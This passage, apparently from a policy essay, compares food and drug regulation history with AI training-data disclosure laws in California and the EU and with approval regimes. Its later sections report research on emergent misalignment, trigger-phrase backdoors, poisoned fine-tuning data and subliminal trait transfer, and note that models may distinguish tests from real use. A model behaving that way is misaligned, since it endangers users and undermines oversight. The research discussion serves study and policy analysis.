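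These inspections show that a developer can open its data to hostile experts without giving the data to competitors. But they are a poor substitute for a regulator, because only someone who can afford a lawsuit can inspect the data, the experts look for their own clients' work, and confidentiality orders keep much of what they find from the public. The lost folders are a good reason for inspectors to use machines that the developer doesn't control.

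### What the EU can examine

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, much more detailed than the public summary. It has to cover where the training data came from and how the developer selected and filtered it. Developers of free, open models are exempt unless their models pose systemic risks.

Under Article 92, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge whether a developer has complied when the documents it supplies are not enough. The office can appoint independent experts and request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code." (An API lets one program use another.) Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's enforcement powers took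 effect on August 2, 2026, and apply to companies wherever they are headquartered.

Article 92 does not mention entering a developer's premises or examining its training data. Source code could include the filtering code, and the AI Office can ask for more information in writing. But an official who wanted to search the data would have to argue that "technical means" covers it. The Act is clearer about high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and gives national authorities a right to full access to their training datasets.

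The Act's preamble further limits checks on the public summaries. The AI Office should monitor whether a developer has published one, "without verifying or proceeding to a work-by-work assessment" of the data for copyright compliance. An official could probably still catch a missing dataset by comparing a summary with the developer's inventory, but the AI Office isn't expected to look for individual books.

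### Objections to inspection

The cost of keeping records seems manageable for a large developer. The K2 Team's largest model takes up 758 gigabytes, so 1,000 checkpoints would need 758 terabytes for the weights alone, about 35 times as much as the training data the team released. Storing them would still be a small expense compared with training. Rechecking 6 percent of a run that used $100 million of computing would cost about $6 million. Fixed costs would be harder on a small company, as they were on small packers, so a law could begin with the largest developers. Roosevelt's argument for funding inspection with a fee also applies to AI.

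Confidentiality is a harder problem for AI than for food. A food inspector can do the job without seeing the company's research, which is why Congress could put most of it off limits. The choice of data for an AI model is often the research, so a similar exclusion would leave an inspector with little to read. The law would have to rely on penalties for inspectors who leak and on secure rooms like OpenAI's.

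Qualified inspectors are scarce. In the mid-1950s the FDA had about 96,000 establishments to cover and could visit only a tenth of them each year. AI has far fewer large developers, but those developers also employ many of the people who could inspect them. The FDA's rules for medical devices offer one way to add inspectors. Under the U.S. Code, a manufacturer can choose an outside inspector from an FDA-approved list only if it did well in its last inspection. The inspector can't have financial ties to the manufacturer and must report any unreasonable health risk at once. The FDA audits the inspectors' work and makes the official judgment itself.

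Letting a company choose its inspector still gives the inspector a reason to be lenient. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 law review note on AI regulation, warns that meat inspectors worked so closely with the packers that the industry could influence them. The regulator would reduce this danger by assigning inspectors and rotating them among developers, though each new inspector would need time to learn a complicated system. A regulator should not rely on outside inspectors until it has enough experts of its own to check their work.

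Inspection works least well for open models, because anyone can download the weights and change them. Food has a similar problem. Slocum thought that much foodborne illness probably came from mishandling in the places where people ate. A regulator could publish a fingerprint of the weights it inspected, so that anyone could check whether a downloaded copy matched. It could also inspect a company like the one behind LeaseHelper, which sells a modified model from a known address. But it can't visit everyone who fine-tunes a model at home and posts the result under a new name, and the fingerprint would show only that their version differs from the inspected one.

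## Prosecution, penalties and cooperation

Chemists and inspectors could find that a food or medicine was illegal, but only a court could punish the seller. Penalties under the 1906 Act were small, and officials got better results from some industries by helping them. AI regulators in Europe have also started by cooperating with developers, though a developer may have much more to lose by being honest than a canner did.

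### Seizures, fines and notices

The 1906 Act gave officials only two ways to remove illegal products from the market, seizure and criminal prosecution, according to the FDA. Injunctions and warning letters came later.

In a criminal case, the Bureau of Chemistry first examined a sample. If it judged the sample adulterated or misbranded, the company had a right to a hearing, and the Secretary of Agriculture then sent the facts to a federal prosecutor. The maximum fine for shipping illegal goods across state lines was $200 for a first offense, or roughly $7,000 today. A later offense could bring a fine of up to $300, a year in prison, or both.

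In a seizure, the government sued the goods themselves, which is why the Bred Spred case is called *United States v. Ten Cases, More or Less*. A judge could order the goods destroyed or sold, but the owner could get them back by paying the costs and posting a bond, often to relabel them. Losing a $2,000 shipment cost a company ten times the maximum fine for a first offense.

After each judgment the department published a numbered notice. The series began in 1908 and had passed 27,700 by April 1938, an average of more than 900 a year. *Adulteration and misbranding of canned shrimp* (National Library of Medicine, 1938), one of that month's notices, records that H. T. Cottam & Co. of New Orleans pleaded guilty and paid a $25 fine. Officials had seized the shrimp in January and February 1937, so a grocer who relied on the notices would have learned of the seizures more than a year later. Other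 fines were higher, but even the maximum was trivial for a company that sold nationally.

### The guaranty

A grocer usually had no way of knowing what was in a sealed can. Section 9 of the Act therefore protected a dealer who held a guaranty that the goods were legal, signed by a manufacturer or wholesaler residing in the United States, and made the guarantor liable instead. This put the risk on a company better placed to know the contents, as the written warranty did in Britain.

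Signing a guaranty for every sale was tedious, so the department let manufacturers file a single one and print its serial number on their labels, with words such as "Guaranteed under the Food and Drugs Act, June 30, 1906." Nobody tested the product first. The manufacturer was guaranteeing its own goods, but many shoppers thought the government was doing so. Dr. Johnson's worthless cancer treatment carried a similar phrase. In 1914 the department ordered the phrase off labels, allowing time to use up old stock. Dealers could still rely on a guaranty in their business papers, where it wouldn't mislead shoppers.

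A similar guaranty could help a company that builds on someone else's AI model. The maker of LeaseHelper, the invented chatbot for tenants, can't check what its base model was trained on, but the base model's developer could sign a statement and accept liability if it was false. Under the 1906 Act's residence rule, a guaranty from Moonshot, a Chinese company, would not have protected Cursor, because American prosecutors could not easily have reached the guarantor. The EU partly addresses this problem by requiring most developers from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

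AI developers could also mislead customers with a similar phrase. Advertising a summary as "published under the EU AI Act" would be truthful, but some customers would assume that an official had approved it.

### The fight over benzoate

Before officials could prosecute anyone over a preservative, somebody had to decide whether it was harmful. Harvey Wiley had fed sodium benzoate to his poison squad and concluded that it damaged their health. H. J. Heinz made ketchup without it, but other manufacturers said they needed it.

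Several of them took their complaint to President Roosevelt in January 1908. At the meeting Wiley also attacked saccharin, which Roosevelt took every day on his doctor's advice. Roosevelt reportedly replied that anyone who called saccharin harmful was an idiot.

Within weeks James Wilson, the Secretary of Agriculture, had appointed a board of five outside scientists to review such questions. Its chairman was Ira Remsen, the president of Johns Hopkins University, whose laboratory had discovered saccharin. Members of the Remsen Board ran their own feeding trials and reported in 1909 that small amounts of benzoate were harmless. The department then allowed benzoate in food if the label declared it, so Wiley could no longer bring cases against manufacturers simply for using it.

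Wilson could overrule Wiley more easily than he could dismiss him. Legal History Blog's *Law and Politics at Bureau of Chemistry* (2025) quotes a coworker who recalled that Wiley's "name was a household word" and that newspapers reported his arrival in any city. American Heritage's *Doctor Wiley and His Poison Squad* says that opponents of the law showed their strength mainly once officials had to enforce it.

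The Remsen Board was probably right about benzoate, although manufacturers also got what they wanted. Wiley's trials had no separate control group, and American food may still legally contain up to 0.1 percent of the preservative. A ban would also have helped Heinz against its competitors. An enforcement agency needs someone to check its science, but the Remsen Board's flaw was its origin in a private complaint to the president by the companies Wiley wanted to regulate.

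### Why the agency turned to advice

Marc Law's *How do Regulators Regulate?* (2006) offers the fullest explanation of how officials got results with such weak penalties. Law examines the agency's enforcement from 1907 to 1938 and argues that it could do little to deter violations, so it could enforce the Act effectively only where it had something to offer companies that complied. It could certify the quality of their products or help them make better ones. Law finds the evidence on the agency's activities consistent with this.

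The reasoning can be put as a rule. A company will comply if

*c* < *p* × *F* + *b*

where *c* is the cost of complying, *p* the chance of being caught, *F* the penalty and *b* whatever the company gains by working with the agency. Suppose a canner would have to spend $300 on a cleaner process, and has a one in ten chance of a $200 fine. The expected fine is only $20, so the canner carries on as before. But if the agency's chemists can show the canner how to prevent $400 worth of spoilage, the cleaner process pays for itself.

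Law credits the agency's investigators with helping improve processed foods, poultry, food colorings and canned goods. Shrimp is the clearest example of certification. Under a 1934 amendment, Gulf Coast packers could have an inspector in the plant and stamp their cans "Production supervised by the U.S. Food and Drug Administration." Unlike the old guaranty phrase, the stamp meant that an official had watched the work.

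The stamp was valuable enough that Marko Skrmetta of the Deer Island Fish & Oyster Company used it unlawfully. He pleaded guilty, and the court fined him $1,000, forty times what Cottam had paid, but suspended payment and put him on probation for a year, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Misbranding of canned shrimp in the unlawful use of sea-food inspection legend*.

The law's main failure was patent medicines. A canner could sell better shrimp after taking the agency's advice, but the seller of a useless tuberculosis cure would have had nothing to sell under an accurate label, so *b* in the rule above was negative for him. Prosecution was the only option, and after 1912 it required proof of fraud. Law and Libecap add that many of these firms were fly-by-night operations, which would have made them hard to pursue even under a better law.

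Law's account fits this pattern well, but it is hard to separate the effects of advice from those of threats. A canner who had seen a competitor lose a shipment had an extra reason to welcome the government's chemists. Food companies were also building national brands in these years and might have improved their products without help. The contrast with patent medicines is the strongest evidence for Law's view, since the same agency applied the same Act to both industries and got very different results.

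### How well officials police nutrition labels

Shen and colleagues treat the modern nutrition panel as a warning for AI labels. They cite the 1994 tests in which 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, and note that the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008.

Both figures correspond to findings in *Food Labeling* (2008), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. But the report's overall findings are more mixed.

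The FDA tested 300 randomly chosen products in 1994 and another 300 in 1996. A label could differ somewhat from the laboratory result because weather and soil affect the nutrients in natural ingredients. For example, a product could have up to 20 percent more calories than its label stated.

| Share of results outside the allowed range | 1994 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A | 48% | 47% |
| Vitamin C | 48% | 12% |
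| Iron | 32% | 31% |
| All nutrients tested | 13% | 9% |

The two 48 percent figures are for different vitamins, and the one for vitamin C had fallen to 12 percent two years later. Most of the numbers on the labels were acceptable. An inaccurate vitamin figure doesn't prove cheating, because the manufacturer may have used an average that didn't fit a particular batch.

Besides the two injunctions, the FDA seized 21 products because of their labels over the same ten years. Between 2002 and 2007 it sent 463 warning letters that mentioned food labels and turned away more than 15,000 imported product lines with labeling violations. Still, 21 seizures in a decade is very few for a country with 65,000 food companies. One of the injunctions was against Natural Ovens Bakery, which by then had broken FDA rules for 20 years.

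GAO also reported worse figures on the FDA's capacity than the ones Shen and colleagues chose. The FDA's nutrition office had the equivalent of about ten full-time staff working on food labeling, with a budget of roughly $1.3 million. From 2001 to 2007, the number of American food companies rose by more than a quarter, but the number inspected fell slightly. The agency couldn't provide its label test results for 2007 because the person who analyzed them had retired. Publicity was also unreliable, as it had been in the days of the printed notices. More than 220 warning letters were missing from the FDA's public database until the auditors asked about them.

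The FDA did no more random tests after 1996. It tested products that already looked suspicious, such as a candy bar whose label listed no fat or sugar, and found violations in 24 percent of them. That is a sensible way for an agency with little money to catch offenders, but it can't show how many labels are wrong overall.

In *The Varieties and Limits of Transparency in U.S. Food Law*, the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling (2014) argues that a lack of resources severely weakens enforcement and that food labels sometimes serve "only to conceal a lie." She doubts that new disclosure rules would help, since the same agencies would have to enforce them.

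Her criticism of the agencies is fair, but the random tests suggest that labels can be mostly accurate even when enforcement is weak. A large food company has a brand to protect, competitors that can test its products, and usually little to gain by misstating the fat in its crackers. Most AI developers also have brands to protect, but their competitors can't test a training data summary in a laboratory, and some developers have a great deal to gain by leaving things out.

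### California's general law

AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own and names no agency to enforce it. Half of the early state food laws also named no enforcement agency, and Law and Libecap describe those laws as window dressing.

California has a substitute in its Unfair Competition Law, which lets the attorney general and some local prosecutors sue a business for practices that break other laws. Shen and colleagues expect AB 2013 to be enforced this way. They note that the maximum civil penalty is $2,500 per violation and that few people in the state government know much about AI.

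The size of that penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If a missing summary counts as one violation, the maximum penalty is less than many companies spend on an hour or two of legal advice. But in 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, under this law and a related one on advertising. The trial judge had charged $1,250 per violation and counted individual marketing communications, such as leaflets, separately. A prosecutor could argue that a developer commits a new violation with every customer it supplies without a proper summary. No court has yet decided how to count violations of AB 2013.

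A judge can also order a business to stop breaking the law. For a developer with billions in revenue, an order to publish a proper summary would probably matter more than the penalty, because defying it would be contempt of court.

Private citizens can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money because of the violation. This rules out most of the people who care about training data. A novelist's loss comes from the copying of her book, and it would be the same if the developer had disclosed the copying. Shen and colleagues add that private plaintiffs can't collect civil penalties. They can ask for a court order or for their money back, so someone with a copyright or privacy claim would do better to sue on that claim.

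California has shown that it can enforce a simple disclosure rule when it makes an agency responsible for doing so. Its privacy agency has taken action against data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, for failing to register and pay the annual fee that funds the state's registry. An official can tell whether a company has registered without understanding its technology, and could just as easily check whether a developer has posted the summary that AB 2013 requires. Deciding whether the summary is good enough would be harder, because the law has no standard form to compare it with.

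### The EU's first requests

The EU's AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor, the office can demand documents, order changes and, in serious cases, ask a developer to withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million, or up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover if that turnover exceeds €500 million.

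| | 1906 Act | AB 2013 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces it | Bureau of Chemistry, through federal prosecutors | No named agency; state and local prosecutors can use a general law | AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $200 for a first offense | $2,500 per violation | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Taking a product off the market | Seizure | Only if a court orders it | The AI Office can ask for withdrawal or recall |
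| Suits by private citizens | None under the Act | Only by people who lost money because of the violation | None created by the Act |

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described them two days later in an interview reported in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It had contacted developers that had not published the training data template or had not answered earlier informal questions about copyright. The number of companies with no summary at all is not public, and Virkkunen did not name any of them.

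The Commission sent some developers of the most advanced models separate questions about safety, asking how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release.

These were the mildest kind of formal request. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine, according to Euractiv. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also fine a company that intentionally or negligently gives it incorrect or misleading information. A developer therefore risks a fine for lying to the AI Office even if nobody can detect the lie by examining the model.

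As far as is publicly known, the Commission had not fined anyone by early December. The AI Accountability Lab's count of published summaries has roughly doubled since early August, and the requests may be part of the reason. But developers released new models during those months, and some would have published summaries anyway.

The AI Office prefers persuasion. According to WSGR Data Advisor, it calls "technical compliance dialogues" its preferred first step and expects to keep holding them. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes its approach before August as "very cooperative." His firm represents AI developers, so he saw this approach first-hand, but he also has clients who would like it to continue.

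He reports that the office has opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build on other developers' models. These could be more useful than more letters, because an engineer who helped download a pirate library knows something that testing the finished model probably couldn't prove. The Bureau of Chemistry needed such people less because it could analyze the product.

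### When honesty leads to a lawsuit

A canner who let in a government chemist might learn that his shrimp was spoiling, fix the problem and say no more about it. A developer has to publish its summary, and authors' lawyers will read it. The rule for compliance therefore needs another term for AI:

*c* + *L* < *p* × *F* + *b*

where *L* is the expected cost of the lawsuits that an honest summary would cause.

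A hypothetical developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined at most €300 million. If naming a pirate library among its sources raised its chance of a €1.5 billion copyright bill by 20 percentage points, disclosure would add €300 million to its expected costs. Even a certain fine of the maximum amount would only match that. If the chance of the fine were one in ten, disclosure would cost ten times as much as it saved. In California, a single $2,500 penalty would hardly affect the calculation.

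Most developers can avoid both full disclosure and silence by publishing a summary so vague that *L* is close to zero, and many have. An official can tell without an inspection that a summary is missing, but proving that one leaves out an important source takes the developer's records or an informant. Where the law requires only general categories, leaving out the source's name may not even be a violation. Larger fines for missing summaries would therefore mostly increase the number of vague ones.

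Cooperation can still work for some developers and some facts. The groups behind Apertus and the K2 models already disclose a great deal, since openness is much of what they offer. A small company may not know how to fill in the EU template and would welcome help, as canners did. Large developers could name their base models, report narrower size ranges and describe their synthetic data with relatively little legal risk. The AI Office should be able to get much of this information through its dialogues.

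An official stamp might persuade other developers to cooperate. A developer that let inspectors check its data inventory could advertise that, and hospitals and banks might pay more for its models. The history of the guaranty suggests that an official must actually have checked something and that the stamp must state what was checked. Competitors also must not be able to copy the stamp without penalty. The government prosecuted Skrmetta to prevent that kind of copying.

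None of this will lead a developer to reveal that it trained on pirated books. Like the patent medicine makers, developers stand to lose money by telling the truth about this. Courts and legislatures can lower *L*, but friendly advice from the AI Office can't. If appeals courts decide that training on books without permission is lawful, developers will have less to fear from naming the books, although they could still be liable for how they obtained the copies. If the courts decide the opposite, developers will have more reason both to buy licenses for future models and to keep quiet about past ones.

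A legislature could cap damages for developers that disclose their past sources by a deadline and pay authors a fixed rate. Authors who could have won more in court would object, with good reason. But many others have never had enough evidence to sue, and the scheme would give them evidence and a payment.

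## Accurate labels on harmful products

The second premise of the case for labeling AI is that buyers know what a product's contents will do to them. Without that knowledge, even truthful labels would not keep them safe. A medicine sold in 1937 shows how this premise can fail, and Congress responded by requiring evidence of safety before sale.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide

By 1937 doctors were treating throat and other infections with tablets or powder of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. That June a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the South wanted it as a liquid. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the company's chief chemist, Harold Cole Watkins, found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, an industrial chemical related to antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture's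 flavor, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested whether it was safe, and no law required a test.

The finished medicine was 72 percent diethylene glycol, 16 percent water and 10 percent sulfanilamide, with a little raspberry extract and saccharin, according to Global Health NOW's *Elixir Sulfanilamide*. Medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys. Ballentine adds that a few simple animal tests would have shown the mixture was deadly.

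Massengill began shipping the elixir in early September. On October 11 doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, told the American Medical Association that patients were dying, and the association's laboratory identified the solvent as the cause. Many of the victims were children with sore throats. They died of kidney failure after one to three weeks of severe pain. Akst's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* puts the death toll at 105, including 34 children.

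The FDA sent nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the rest of the medicine. One woman told an inspector that she had destroyed her bottle, but he kept asking how and found it unbroken in the alley where she had thrown it. Officials recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons, and patients had drunk the rest.

The legal basis for this search was the word "elixir," which implied a solution in alcohol. The medicine contained no alcohol, so it was misbranded, and the government seized it 25 times on that charge. If Massengill had called it a "solution," the FDA would have had no authority to recover it. Walter Campbell, who ran the agency, complained that he had to rely on "a technical and trivial charge of misbranding."

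The company's owner, Samuel Massengill, later pleaded guilty and paid a $16,800 fine, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Adulteration and misbranding of Elixir Sulfanilamide*. By October 1938 the victims' families had collected more than $150,000 in damages, TIME's *Medicine* reported. Massengill had earlier denied any responsibility, saying "there was no error in the manufacture of the product." He was right in a narrow sense, since tests found that the ingredients were exactly what the company had said, as Akst notes.

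### Why a longer label would not have saved them

The label did not mention diethylene glycol, and the 1906 Act did not require Massengill to add it, since medicine labels had to declare only eleven drugs. If the label had listed every ingredient with its percentage, a parent would have read an unfamiliar chemical name. Watkins, the professional chemist who chose the solvent, evidently didn't know it was poisonous. A. S. Calhoun, a doctor who had prescribed sulfanilamide for years, gave the elixir to six patients who died, one of them a close friend.

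The word "morphine" on a syrup label could warn people because doctors and druggists already knew what morphine did. Only a few researchers knew what diethylene glycol did. A full ingredient list on the elixir might have helped a little, because a druggist who had read the research could have refused to stock it. The American Medical Association also would not have had to ask Massengill what was in it. But most people who took the elixir would still have had no reason to refuse it.

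### The safety rule of 1938

A bill to replace the 1906 Act had already spent five years in Congress, according to the FDA's *Part II*. Its opponents fought over who should police advertising and how often officials could seize the same product, while apple growers wanted courts to be able to overturn limits on insecticide residues. The bill would have let officials seize dangerous medicines, but it didn't require anyone to test medicines before selling them until Congress added that rule after the deaths.

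Section 505 of the U.S. Congress' *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) applied to any "new drug," meaning roughly one that experts did not yet generally recognize as safe for the uses on its label. Before selling it across state lines, a company had to send the government

- full reports of its safety tests
- a full list of the ingredients and a statement of the composition
- a description of how and where it would make the drug
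- samples, if officials asked for them
- the proposed label.

The application took effect on the sixtieth day unless officials refused it or postponed the decision, which they could do for up to 180 days after the filing. They had to refuse it if the company had left out reasonable tests, if the results failed to show that the drug was safe, or if they had too little information to decide. Missing evidence now counted against the manufacturer, whereas under the 1906 Act the government had to prove that an added ingredient might hurt someone, as the bleached flour case showed.

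Officials could also suspend a drug later if experience showed it was unsafe or if the application contained an important false statement. Sellers could not use labels or advertisements to suggest that an application had taken effect, which prevented a repeat of the misleading phrase "Guaranteed under the Food and Drugs Act."

The Act's labeling rules did much less. A drug label had to name the active ingredients and certain listed substances, such as chloroform and mercury, even if they were inactive. Diethylene glycol was not on the list, so a company could have argued that it was only a solvent and left it off the label. The rule also did not apply to most drugs dispensed on a doctor's prescription. So the Act would have stopped the elixir mainly by making Massengill send the full recipe and its test results to officials who could judge them.

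The safety rule had gaps. It exempted older drugs whose labels still recommended the same uses, and it let companies supply untested drugs to qualified experts for research. In the early 1960s the FDA kept thalidomide off the American market, and Ballentine credits the 1938 rule. The sedative caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. But the company that wanted to sell it in the United States had already given it to more than a thousand American doctors as an experimental drug, and at least 17 babies were born with the defects. In 1962, Congress amended the Act to require evidence that new drugs are both effective and safe.

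### Emergent misalignment

Like Watkins, an AI developer can know exactly what went into a product and still misjudge the result. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 short exchanges. In each, a user asked for help with code and received code with an undisclosed security flaw. The team removed examples whose comments or variable names revealed the flaw.

The team then asked the model unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or what a bored person could try. On eight such questions, about 20 percent of the answers were misaligned, meaning here that they favored harming or controlling people or gave dangerous advice. In some, the model proposed that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment because training on one narrow task had changed the model's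 behavior on unrelated ones.

They ran the same test on models fine-tuned with other data:

| Fine-tuning data | How a general summary might describe it | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code for users who wanted ordinary help | 6,000 machine-written coding examples | About 20% |
| The same insecure code, for users who asked for it to teach a security class | 6,000 machine-written coding examples | Close to 0% |
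| Secure code | 6,000 machine-written coding examples | Close to 0% |

A summary under California's AB 2013 could describe all three datasets in the same words. A stricter law might make the developer write "contains insecure code," but that warning would apply equally to the harmful model and the one trained for the security class. Their training data differed in why the users had asked for the code, which no ingredient list would record.

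Experts did no better at predicting the result. Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a list of possible outcomes and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the actual outcomes as highly surprising.

The 20 percent figure comes from eight questions that the team chose because they brought out the effect. On a wider set, the share of misaligned answers was about 6 percent. The team also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a certain phrase, and it gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was there. This behavior would be easy to miss in testing, like a backdoor from poisoned data.

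Later research suggests that labels are even less useful. Other groups have produced emergent misalignment with bad medical advice and risky financial tips. Researchers at Anthropic reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Clarke and colleagues found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (November 2026) that adding clean data to bad data can strengthen a harmful effect that the bad data barely had alone.

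### Subliminal learning

In these experiments an inspector who read the code closely could at least have found the flaws. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a trait can also pass from one model to another through data with no visible connection to it. They called this subliminal learning, and their main experiment had four steps:

1. They gave a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, standing instructions to love owls.
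2. They had this "teacher" continue lists of random numbers.
3. They threw out every reply that contained anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the "student," on 10,000 of the remaining lists.

The student named the owl as its favorite animal in more than 60 percent of its answers, up from 12 percent before the training. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the instructions showed no such change.

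A preference for owls is harmless, so the team repeated the experiment with a teacher that had been made misaligned by training on insecure code. This time they also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Nearly 10 percent of the student's answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. Labeling the student's fine-tuning data "lists of numbers" would be accurate but would not disclose this risk.

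The explanation lies in the weights. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights, and let *d* be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. The student then takes one small training step toward imitating the teacher's output on any subject at all, which changes its own weights by *s*. Cloud and colleagues proved that

*s* · *d* ≥ 0

The product on the left is positive when the two changes point in broadly the same direction and negative when they point in opposite directions. So the step can't move the student away from the teacher's trait, and it moves the student partly toward that trait unless the product is zero. The proof covers only very small steps, but the experiments suggest the effect lasts through ordinary fine-tuning.

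The proof depends on the teacher and student sharing starting weights. In experiments, the trait mostly failed to pass between models built on different base models. The K2 Team took its synthetic mathematics from Alibaba's and OpenAI's models, so that data should carry little risk of this kind. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra partly on the output of three of its earlier models, and outsiders don't know whether it shares starting weights with them.

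This gives lawmakers a reason to require the names of both the base model and the models that generated synthetic data. The EU template includes these names, while California's disclosure covers only whether the developer used synthetic data. But here even the names would not have distinguished the teacher with the owl instructions from the one without them, because both were GPT-4.1 nano.

### How much of the second premise survives

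The California committee wrote that whether a model's outputs are useful and fair depends entirely on its data. Both sets of experiments support part of that claim, since the researchers changed the models' behavior by changing the data. A description of the data can also support some rough predictions, such as that a model trained on almost no Finnish won't write good Finnish. But the description didn't help predict which of Betley's models would tell people to harm themselves, and somebody had to ask the models questions to find out.

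The same is true of bias. Shen and colleagues argue that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. They add that no current disclosure law covers the ways a training algorithm can correct for lopsided data.

Supporters of disclosure can reply that many people want to know what a model contains for reasons other than predicting its behavior, much as people buy fair-trade coffee without expecting it to taste better. However well the model behaves, a novelist wants to know whether a developer copied her book, and a tenant wants to know whether a company used his lease. Child abuse images are illegal to possess even if a model trained on them never produces one. And if a benchmark's questions were in the training data, the model's score on it is a poor measurement.

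Shen and colleagues also consider how the people who label data are treated. They cite reports that Kenyan workers did traumatic labeling work without job security, and note that California already requires large retailers and manufacturers to disclose what they do about slavery in their supply chains. An AI buyer might want similar information, which no test of a model could provide.

This is the best defense of training data laws, but it supports different laws from the present ones. The novelist can't learn whether her book was used from a statement like "Some of the data may be copyrighted." Disclosure also isn't enough by itself to protect her. Shen and colleagues note that if courts decide that training on copyrighted work is fair use, knowing that her book was used won't give her a legal claim. Accepting this defense also means giving up the campaigners' promise that ordinary users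 could read the summaries to find out which system will treat them better.

### The case for approval before release

If people can't tell how a model will behave from what it contains, a government could require developers to provide evidence of the model's behavior before release, as Congress did for drugs. AB 2013 doesn't require a safety test, and the EU's rules for general-purpose models don't require official approval before release. The idea has had support inside the industry. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he would create an agency to license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities."

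In *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, Keith Lindsey compares the 1906 Act's focus on ingredients with SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Lindsey objects that these thresholds measure inputs, and argues that a law should be based on what a model can do. He points to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which took about 3 percent of that computing to train but outscored the leading models of a few months earlier on one test of general ability. He adds that SB 1047 required developers to assess risks but not to prove to an official that a model was safe.

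The comparison slightly misrepresents SB 1047, which used the amount of computing to decide which developers had to assess their models, not as a measure of safety. But the objection to thresholds is sound, and Betley's experiment strengthens it. Fine-tuning on 6,000 short examples takes a tiny fraction of the computing used to train GPT-4o. It would fall far below the EU's threshold for treating a modified model as a new one, yet it turned an ordinary assistant into one that sometimes recommended violence.

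The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that approval is probably the strongest point at which a government can intervene. A drug company has to satisfy the FDA before it can sell a drug, whereas large technology firms can treat fines as a cost of doing business. The institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, also values approval for the knowledge it produces, because drug companies learned much more about how their products worked once they needed evidence to sell them. It wants AI developers to show that their products do some good as well as that they are safe, as drug makers have had to do since 1962.

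The institute doesn't endorse a new agency. It finds that the FDA's approach fits finished applications best, because all the harms a base model might cause are hard to list in advance. For base models it wants, at a minimum, clear documentation, including of the training data, so that people can evaluate the applications built on them. Training data summaries would then have a small but useful role as part of the file an examiner reads.

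### Use, dose and endpoint

In 2024, Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell considered when approval regulation would suit the most advanced AI models. By approval regulation they mean a government license that depends on a required minimum of experiments. They think a simple copy of the drug system would fit badly, for four reasons. The product is hard to define. Nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the possible harms. Harm can spread beyond the people who use the product. And the work is divided among many companies, so it is unclear who should apply for the license. They don't rule approval out, but they suggest that governments learn from milder rules first, while researchers develop better tests.

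Officials applying the 1938 Act judged whether a drug was safe "under the conditions prescribed, recommended, or suggested" on its label. A company can test a sore throat drug on people with sore throats, but a general-purpose model has no label that specifies its use. The same model may write a poem, help choose job applicants and run commands on a company's computers, and a good result in one of these uses is weak evidence of how it will perform in the others.

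Models also have no equivalent of a dose. The danger of diethylene glycol depended on how much a patient drank, while a model's danger depends more on what people connect it to and who is using it. A model with access to a bank account can do harm that the same model in a chat window cannot, and a single answer to a would-be poisoner may do more harm than a million answers to harmless requests.

Drug trials also need an endpoint, a result chosen in advance to decide whether the drug worked, such as whether patients are alive after five years. Developers can report dozens of benchmark scores for a general model, but there is no agreed combination of scores that shows a model is safe. A drug also has the same chemistry in a trial as in a pharmacy, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a good test result may not hold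 in real use.

These objections are much weaker for a product with a single use, such as LeaseHelper, the invented chatbot that explains rental contracts to tenants. Examiners could ask it 1,000 tenants' questions and have housing lawyers mark the answers. The endpoint could be the share of answers that would cause a tenant to lose money or a legal right. The lawyers would probably also notice how often it recommended the company's own mediation service, which neither training data summary would reveal. But a company might update the chatbot every month, and given Betley's results, an examiner couldn't safely assume that a small update had a small effect.

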